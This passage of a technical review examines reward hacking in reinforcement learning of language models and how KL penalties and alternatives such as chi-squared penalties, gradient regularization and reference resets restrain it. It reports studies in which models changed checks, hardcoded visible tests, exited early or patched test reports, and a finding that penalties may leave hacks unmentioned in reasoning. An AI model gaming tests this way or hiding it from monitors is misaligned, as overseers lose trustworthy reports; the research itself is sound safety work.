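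Fine-tuning on thousands of answers changes many things besides the probability of an exploit, so the team also repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing the hacks, fewer than 200 examples, from the data. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without exploits, more than in any other condition tested.

The next experiment tested whether the share of hacks matters apart from the amount of data. The team built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three smaller models on each set. Hacking took longest to appear in all three models when the share was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% whatever the share. With the 5% share, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached between 45% and 52% with the larger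 shares.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data matters more than their number. Nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples led to a hacking rate below 20%, while 100 hacks among 2,000 examples led to about 80%. The two experiments also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning, so this comparison isolates the effect of the share less well than those at a fixed dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning a model takes a roughly constant number of examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

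Fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may also protect against hacking. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of its answers after direct reinforcement learning, but in 19% after fine-tuning on data in which 5% of the examples were hacks. The honest examples may have taught it to solve more problems, which would leave it less to gain from the exploit.

The contaminated data seem to have determined both which exploit the models learned and how often they used it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always changed the check, as o4-mini had done in its own hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained without the contaminated examples, always changed the problem. Some of this difference could come from the models' sizes or earlier training.

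Contamination can also weaken a KL penalty if the fine-tuned model serves as the reference. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in 100,000, its score advantage is 1, and β is 0.2. The tilted optimum then uses it 0.15% of the time. If fine-tuning raises its probability to 1.2%, matching the data, the optimum uses it 64% of the time. The penalty is measured from a model that has already learned the exploit, so always using it now costs 4.4 nats, compared with 11.5 before. The penalty weight would have to rise just to restore the earlier protection. (The UK AI Security Institute has tested how much different KL weights restrain hacking in practice.)

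The effect of this training also extended beyond the arithmetic task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the team gave models a few visible tests and kept the rest hidden. A judge looked for solutions that copied or hardcoded the visible answers. Among the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, it flagged 3% before this training and 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the arithmetic task. This exploit differed from the one the model had mainly learned in the arithmetic task, which was to replace the check. The judge's agreement with human graders was only moderate to substantial, so the 3% in particular could be quite inaccurate.

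### Related models with different training

Thaman compares two models that share a pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of its runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

The overall gap is clear, but the rate for DeepSeek-V3 is imprecise. The study's design gives about 275 scored runs per model, so 0.6% is roughly two exploits. Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on each of four task families. With about 70 runs per family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%, so it is unclear how he obtained those figures. His argument that all four families agree should therefore count as little additional evidence.

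The comparison also can't establish how much reinforcement learning increased the rate. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning may have made exploits rarer than they were in that base. Part of the gap would then come from that fine-tuning, which R1-Zero never received. Thaman describes the comparison as observational for this reason. He also finds that models trained mainly for reasoning have higher rates than their more conventionally trained counterparts at all four companies in the study, but those models differ in many other ways.

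Khursheed and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments, because they measured the same models before and after training. They trained GPT-OSS-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments where every task had an exploit that earned reward. The model's hack rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench rose from 3% to 38%.

They then tested whether teaching the model a set of principles beforehand would prevent this. In character training, they used synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning to instil five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. In one version, the rules were binding only because a written constitution assigned them, and in the other they followed from a broader value. After reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking, the first model hacked on 52% of the problems and the second on 13%.

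For comparison, the team trained both models on bug-fixing tasks with tests that the models could not edit. Afterwards, they hacked at rates of 0.5% and 6.4%. The first model's rate was also 0.5% before this training, or a single hack in about 200 attempts. When training rewarded hacks, the same model came to hack on half of the problems. On the harder bug-fixing set, training with protected tests reduced hacking in both models. Reinforcement learning on code therefore makes cheating common only when the reward can be exploited.

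The gap between 52% and 13% could be due to chance, because Khursheed and colleagues ran the protected training only once per model and put each version through character training only once. They say the gap does not exceed the variation between repeats. Also, every task in the hackable environments had an exploit, while a normal training set would have exploits in fewer of its tasks.

Character training did have a lasting effect on written tasks whose prompts describe an easily gamed grading method, such as counting certain phrases. On these tasks, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as GPT-OSS-20b, even after all the models had learned to hack in code. So training can make an exploit less likely under the reference model for one kind of prompt while leaving it likely enough to be learned for another.

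### How little is known about pretrained models

According to these measurements, post-trained models already use simple exploits, such as fitting a program to the visible tests, often enough that they will easily turn up during training. More complicated exploits may be so rare that nobody has measured them, but training on easier ones can make them common enough to turn up too. EleutherAI says that its fine-tuning examples included none of the exploit types it tested, yet by the last checkpoint the four complicated types had a combined rate of 44%.

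These rates cannot be assumed to hold for base models. Post-training can make cheating rarer by teaching a model to follow the user's intent, or more common if its data contain hacks or if earlier reinforcement learning rewarded them. GPT-OSS-20b and o4-mini had both undergone reinforcement learning before these tests, so even their "before" rates may be partly due to flawed rewards in that training.

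Two of the eight models used by Khalifa and colleagues may be base models. The paper describes all eight as instruction-tuned, but it lists Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without the "Instruct" that normally marks the tuned versions. If so, one of the two models that learned to hack through direct reinforcement learning was a base model. On HumanEval, the judge flagged 4% of the passing solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before any further training, about the same as for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That would be the closest figure here to a measured exploit rate for a base model, but it depends on an ambiguous model name and an imperfect judge.

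R1-Zero provides indirect evidence because it learned to exploit tests without any fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so contaminated fine-tuning examples can't be the cause. But nobody reports how often its base model used the same exploits, so they could have been present from the start, or reinforcement learning could have built them up from smaller steps. Sampling the base model on Thaman's tasks would help settle this, although it might fail many of them because it can't follow the instructions or use the tools.

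## What the KL penalty prevents and what it leaves open

The KL penalty works best against text that the reference policy would almost never write, especially text that is unlikely throughout. It works less well when an exploit is already fairly common under the reference policy, or when a rare output has an extremely high score. Researchers have proposed steeper penalties, changes to the reference and corrections to the reward, but only some of these do much to suppress an exploit that is already probable.

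### Where the penalty helps

Strange text incurs a large KL penalty because it adds divergence at every token. The over-optimized summaries of Stiennon and colleagues diverged from the reference model by 250 nats. At β = 0.1, they would have had to score 25 points higher than the reference model's usual summaries to offset the penalty. That is 25 standard deviations on the reward scale that Ziegler and colleagues used.

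Training without the KL penalty can leave a model worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 by the larger model. Training with no regularization lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. These are medians over five runs. The KL result uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which designers could not identify without measuring the true reward. Even at that weight, the penalty mostly prevented a loss and allowed only a small gain.

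Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty on several tasks. For GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the table gives test accuracy. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it gives the share of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to a reference answer. The last column gives results for gradient regularization, which is discussed below as an alternative to the KL penalty.

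| Task and policy | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with an LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with an LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with automatic checks, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with automatic checks, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AlpacaFarm with a reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
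| AlpacaFarm with a reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm with a reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The GSM8K policies started from Qwen2.5 instruct models, which are fully post-trained, and the AlpacaFarm policies started from supervised fine-tuned models. The judge was another small Qwen2.5 model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, policies learned to raise their scores with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy lost almost all its accuracy. The KL penalty prevented this. With automatic checks, which are harder to exploit, the penalty made the smaller policy worse and barely affected the larger one.

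In the summarization runs in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a policy also did much better with the penalty than without it. None of these experiments measured how often the exploits appeared before training. But answers full of brackets and made-up tags were probably rare under the reference model, so we would expect the penalty to prevent exploits of this kind.

### Rare outputs with extreme scores

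The KL penalty for a rare output grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its proxy reward can in principle grow without limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when the reward outweighs the penalty. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error, and the result depends on how fast the probability of very large errors falls. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of an error exceeding t eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential function of t, whereas in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly than any exponential.

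"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The construction raises the probability of outputs that score above a very high threshold t to c/t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. As t increases, the policy produces these outputs less often, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

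For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² under the reference. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs raises its average reward by more than 10 at a divergence of 0.01 nats. With a threshold of a million, a policy can achieve the same gain at 0.00015 nats. If the chance were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, achieving that gain this way would require about 10 nats at any high threshold.

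For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite for every β, so the tilted optimum does not exist and no penalty weight is large enough to bound the proxy reward. Yet the policy in the example behaves like the reference in 999 outputs out of 1,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence, even though the proxy reward becomes huge. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

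They don't claim that training must end up there. Many other policies also earn a very high reward, and which one training finds depends on how it proceeds. More hopefully, they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward at the tilted optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. But they acknowledge that independence is unrealistic. For instance, a reward model that overrates padding makes errors that depend on the kind of answer.

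A fixed KL budget may not help either. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks, and how extreme the hacks are. When the proxy reward is already very large, lowering quality reduces divergence and loses little reward, while hacking less often loses a lot. They therefore expect quality to fall back towards the reference policy's, though they argue this informally rather than prove it.

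Kwa and colleagues examined whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had generated at temperature 1. The scores were roughly normal, which means light-tailed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, and Starling's were ambiguous.

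Sampling gives little information about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 or 0.03 points of reward, depending on a sign in the paper's arithmetic. At the same distance, a policy could always write outputs from the top 0.00016% of Llama's distribution by reward. A stronger search might have found higher scores. The distribution of total reward is also only indirect evidence about the error.

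A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. An automatic test that gives 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, and neither does a judge that scores from 1 to 5. Designers can also clip a reward model's scores, though this could distort training if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Clipping doesn't prevent a common exploit with an ordinary score, such as the stock reply in the earlier judge example. A heavy-tailed exploit can dominate the average reward even if it appears only once in 1,000 answers, whereas an exploit with a modest score must appear in a large share of them.

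### Coding exploits at three KL weights

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested several KL penalty weights in an environment where cheating was easy. They mainly wanted to replicate, with open models, a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tests also became misaligned on unrelated tasks.

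The policies solved competition problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5% of them. Three exploits worked on every problem. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that changed the test report to "passed". Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the required format for reasoning.

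In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. The team trained four models at KL weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B had been through supervised fine-tuning, while GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b had been through OpenAI's full post-training. All four learned to hack under most of the KL weights.

The exceptions do not suggest that the penalty prevented hacking. In the main runs, Olmo-7B failed to learn hacking even at a penalty weight of 0, where the penalty had no effect. A reader repeating the experiment reported that the model hacked 100% of the time after 300 steps. In an appendix to the original post, two other Olmo-7B runs, at weights of 0 and 0.02, hacked at similar rates. One Olmo-32B run learned to hack and then stopped hacking. The team also had trouble getting GPT-OSS-120b to hack consistently.

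Further runs with Olmo-32B included a KL weight of 0.1 and different descriptions of the exploits. Lower weights led to earlier and more consistent hacking. A KL penalty can therefore slow the learning of an exploit, even if it doesn't reliably prevent it.

These weights are all small relative to the reward. If we take the reward of 4 points for passing at face value, the tilt at a weight of 0.02 is e²⁰⁰, enough to make almost any exploit dominant. Even at 0.1, the tilt is e⁴⁰. To keep an exploit that the reference uses 1% of the time below 50%, the weight β would have to be at least 0.87. This comparison is rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, and an implementation may average the penalty over tokens. But the experiment tests only weak penalties. It provides no evidence that a much stronger penalty would fail, or that a policy could still learn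 to program better under one.

The prompt probably mattered too. Describing an exploit in the prompt, as the hints discussed earlier did, makes the exploit more probable under the reference model, so the trained policy receives a smaller KL penalty for using it.

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that the policies' reasoning was less honest at a higher KL weight. Without a penalty, the policies tended to discuss the exploit before using it. With a weight of 0.02, they more often reasoned about how to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. This finding rests on one comparison each for Olmo-7B and Olmo-32B, and the researchers say they have not done enough runs to claim that the penalty causes the difference.

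A KL penalty could lead a policy to hack without revealing it in its reasoning, because reasoning is usually much longer than the code that carries out an exploit. If a plan to cheat adds 0.05 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, it adds 50 nats, while a hack at the end of ordinary reasoning might add only 10. The policy can then reduce its penalty by keeping the reference's usual reasoning and changing only the final code. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the policies had memorized the exploits and no longer needed to reason about them. In a small check on one of the released models, a reader deleted the reasoning, and all 20 samples still hacked. If the penalty does have this effect, a weak one could leave hacking in place and make it harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning.

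In the document-trained setting, the team described the exploits in about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers instead of in the prompt. They fine-tuned the models on these documents, then gave them a short round of instruction training. The Olmo models started from pretrained checkpoints with no post-training, and the GPT-OSS models started from the released versions. Before reinforcement learning, when the prompt didn't describe the exploits, the document-trained models hacked very rarely and the original models never did.

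Both Olmo models then reliably learned to hack, in two runs each, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The team had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more answers per problem, before any of the document-trained models learned to hack. All these runs used a KL weight of 0, so they are evidence that training can amplify a very rare exploit, but they don't test whether a penalty would stop it. According to the post's summary, the effect on reasoning appeared in both settings, but the post describes no comparison of KL weights for the document-trained models.

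The team also mistakenly trained some document-trained models with prompts that described the exploits. All four models then learned to hack, including the two GPT-OSS models that had not done so without the description. Olmo-32B hacked in these runs without mentioning it in its reasoning. The post implies but doesn't state that these runs used a KL penalty weight of 0, like the other document-trained runs. If so, the KL penalty cannot be the only cause of unmentioned hacking.

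The results on wider misalignment were mixed. Golechha and colleagues report more misalignment without the KL penalty when models reasoned openly about hacking, but their average misalignment rates for Olmo-7B in the prompted setting were 4.0% at a penalty weight of 0 and 4.3% at 0.02.

### A steeper penalty on rare outputs

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the χ² divergence to KL. It is the average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over the trained policy's outputs, minus one, so it grows in proportion to an exploit's rarity under the base model, while KL grows with the logarithm of that rarity. If the trained policy always uses an exploit that had a 2% probability under the base model, the KL is 3.9 nats and the χ² divergence is 49. If the exploit's probability was one in a billion, the KL is 20.7 nats and the χ² divergence is about a billion.

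Their guarantee covers probable exploits as well as rare ones. Write ρ for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Whenever the bracket is positive, the true reward must have risen. With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that always gave the 2% reply would need a proxy gain of more than 4.2 standard deviations to make the bracket positive. But designers must know the correlation to use this rule, and an estimate from labelled samples can be too high if the samples contain none of the overrated outputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy will make the bracket positive.

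The ratio of an output's new probability to its old one grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a χ² penalty, which also gives outputs below some score zero probability. Both results follow from setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, and the χ² result also holds for the square root of χ², which Laidlaw and colleagues use.

A small example shows the advantage of the χ² penalty. In it, 78% of the reference's answers score 0, 20% are good answers that score 0.5, and 2% are exploits that score 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimum consists of 94% exploits. No β raises the share of good answers above about 45%. With a penalty of 0.06 times χ², the optimum is 83% good answers and 17% exploits. Exploits are still eight times as common as in the reference, but the χ² penalty keeps the highest-scoring outputs from displacing all the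 others.

In the language-model experiment, policies with a χ² penalty reached a slightly higher true reward than those with a KL penalty (16.94 versus 16.81) and varied less between runs. The team tried χ² weights as low as one ten-thousandth of the proxy reward's standard deviation. At that weight, the guarantee would hold only if the correlation were almost perfect.

Laidlaw and colleagues got larger gains by measuring divergence over the situations a policy reaches, which they call its occupancy measure, and not just over the actions it chooses in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, doses slightly smaller than the reference policy's led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, about the same as the reference policy's −72.6 thousand, while a χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand. The two ways of measuring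 divergence are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Preferring flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularization, which does not use a reference policy. They subtract a multiple of the policy gradient's squared length from the training objective. This length measures how sharply the average reward changes when the model's parameters change, so training favours flat regions, where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward.

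They argue that the proxy is also more accurate in flat regions. If two similar answers should be about equal in quality but get very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy in a sharp region produces many such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't apply directly to text, where there is no obvious measure of distance between answers.

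As the earlier table shows, gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty on every task. In the runs with a judge and no regularization, the gradient grew just as hacking began. Gradient regularization also prevented a milder failure in runs where automatic checks gave separate rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Without it, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on formatting, which was easier, and became less accurate. Regularization adds only modest computation. In one experiment, it increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

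A probable exploit could be harder to prevent in this way. If a stock reply earns a high score on every prompt, and small changes in wording don't affect that score, the reward around it is flat. Once the policy gives the reply almost every time, the gradient is close to zero. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima and even cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this. The exploits in their experiments, such as superfluous brackets and tags, seem to have been at sharp maxima.

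### Sharpening the reference

Another approach changes the reference distribution itself. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the reference's probabilities to a power α before applying the tilt:

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^α · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilted optimum. A larger α concentrates probability on the reference's most probable outputs, and as α grows with β fixed, only the mode remains. The method works like soft best-of-n, except that an output's chance of selection also depends on its probability under the reference. It does not retrain the model.

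Whether sharpening suppresses an exploit depends on the probability of each exploiting output, as well as their total probability. If a stock reply is a single sequence with a 2% probability, and a million equally probable good answers share the other 98%, sharpening at α = 2 raises the stock reply to 99.8% even if it earns no extra reward. If the exploit is instead spread evenly over 20,000 wordings, its total stays at about 2%. Sharpening therefore helps against rare strings, but it can strongly favour fixed replies, empty outputs and copied prompts, which are often the most probable single outputs.

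Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice science questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. They gave it artificial proxy rewards of varying accuracy and chose α and β using 200 questions with known answers. The model answered 63.4% of questions correctly under ordinary sampling and 66.1% when it always chose its most probable answer. With a poor proxy, the calibrated method stayed near these levels, while simply following the proxy did much worse. When the proxy was right less than 40% of the time, calibration gave it a negative weight, so that its preference for an answer counted as evidence against that answer.

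On GSM8K, the team combined the probabilities that four models gave to each sampled answer. When Gemma-3-1B generated the answers, this raised accuracy from 43.7% to 60.1%, slightly above the 59.4% achieved by the strongest version of best-of-n. When Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, generated them, best-of-n did slightly better.

These tasks are favourable because a single letter can't be degenerate text, and the known answers make it possible to learn how much to trust each model. On GSM8K, the team also averaged log-probabilities over tokens to avoid favouring short answers. In open-ended writing, that average would favour repetition loops, which have very low perplexity.

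### Correcting the score before training

If an exploit is probable and has a high score, the most direct remedy is to lower its score, but it is hard to find enough examples to label. Dandapanthula and colleagues, whose simple model of rare, overrated outputs appeared earlier, propose envelope sampling to find them. A team first optimizes the policy against the uncorrected judge, then has experts label a suitable sample of the policy's outputs. The team uses these labels to correct the judge and restarts training from the original reference policy.

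Each output y appears in the sample in proportion to

s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−σ/β)),

where s is its probability under the optimized policy and σ is the largest error in its score that the team wants to allow for. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the worst-case factor by which the errors that remain on the labelled distribution can grow after training. In their example with 100 bad outputs, about 1,500 labels would find them all with 95% confidence, provided that β is small enough for optimization to expose the errors. That compares with about 460,000 ordinary samples.

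The method works differently for varied exploits and fixed ones. Long answers nearly always have tiny values of s, so the formula gives them almost the same weight per unit of probability, and the team in effect labels ordinary outputs of the optimized policy. If three quarters of those outputs are padded, about three quarters of the labelled answers will be padded too. But if a single stock reply makes up 75% of the optimized policy's outputs, the rest is spread over a vast number of answers, and σ/β is 5, the formula draws the stock reply only about 2.6% of the time, because it shifts weight towards less probable outputs. A set of 256 labels would still contain about seven copies, enough to reveal the problem.

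Dandapanthula and colleagues report that correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking in clinical note writing and in the flattery experiment described earlier, while correcting it with the original model's outputs did not. The method assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge are fairly close to the original judge, which a team usually can't verify. The correction must also generalize from the labelled examples, as training on truncated answers did for the repaired judges described earlier.

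*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* changes the reward model without new labels. At each step, best-of-n selects the answers that the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers the scores of those answers relative to the reference model's typical answers, while still fitting the reward model to the original human comparisons. On summarization, this raised the share of best-of-n summaries preferred to human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

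This method is well suited to probable exploits, because best-of-n can only select outputs that the reference model already produces. It can't correct a preference in the human comparisons themselves, such as the preference for copied text in Ziegler and colleagues' news summaries. If people chose the exploit, lowering its score would make the reward model worse at predicting their choices. The theoretical guarantee also holds only relative to policies whose outputs the preference data cover.

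### Moving the reference during training

Some training methods periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which lets the policy keep improving under a fairly strong penalty. Ackermann and colleagues find that these reference resets can lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the policy gradient first grows and the reward improves quickly. Later, the gradient and the reward model's error on the policy's outputs both shrink. The effect occurs only if training continues for some time after the reward stops rising.

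They tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using supervised fine-tuned models as the initial reference and a larger reward model as the true reward. Scored by the larger model, resets raised the policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia-1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia-2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed KL penalty for one model size and worse for the other two.

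In theory, the tilt also accumulates across resets. If training reaches the optimum each time, each round multiplies every output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). After i rounds, the policy is the same as the optimum for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/i, as Ackermann and colleagues also note.

The KL penalty for using an exploit therefore shrinks as the exploit becomes more common. With an initial probability of 10⁻⁴, a score advantage of 1 and β = 0.2, the exploit reaches 1.5% after one round, 69% after two and 99.7% after three. At the start, always using it would add 9.2 nats to the KL divergence. Relative to the updated reference, it would add 4.2 nats after the first round and 0.4 after the second. The logged KL divergence might stay small throughout, because each comparison is with a policy that already uses the exploit more than the one before.

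The benefits that Ackermann and colleagues found must come from how training proceeds, since lowering β with a fixed reference did not match them. Real training may not reach the optimum in each round and may settle in regions where the reward model makes fewer errors. This does not protect against a reward model that consistently overrates a whole class of common outputs.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason to use resets. They prove that simple policy-gradient training can make the best responses exponentially rare before it makes them common, even while the average reward rises. A KL penalty to the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the maximum reward. Their example has a single prompt, exact gradients and an initial model that gives the best response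 a probability of at least one in six. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, reliable improvement. For simplified models that learn on top of fixed features, they prove that the number of samples and steps several such methods need depends on how often the original model gives a best response.

Huang and colleagues treat the reward as the real goal. If it is a flawed proxy, the "best" responses in their theorem are simply the highest-scoring ones, which may be exploits. A method that reliably finds responses the original model already produces would then also find the exploits that model is likely to produce.

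Work on image generators suggests one way to limit the accumulated tilt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that a reference that follows the policy too closely can let the policy drift and amplify reward hacking. They keep the moving reference but add a second KL penalty that ties the policy to the fixed pretrained model. They adjust the strength of this penalty according to the reward, so that it slows early learning less but still limits reward hacking later.

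If the second penalty has a constant weight β₂ and each round reaches its optimum, repeated resets converge to a policy proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β₂). The weight of the penalty to the moving reference affects only the speed of convergence. With β₂ = 0.2, the 10⁻⁴ exploit settles at 1.5% however many resets there are, but an exploit that the fixed model already used 2% of the time would reach 75%.
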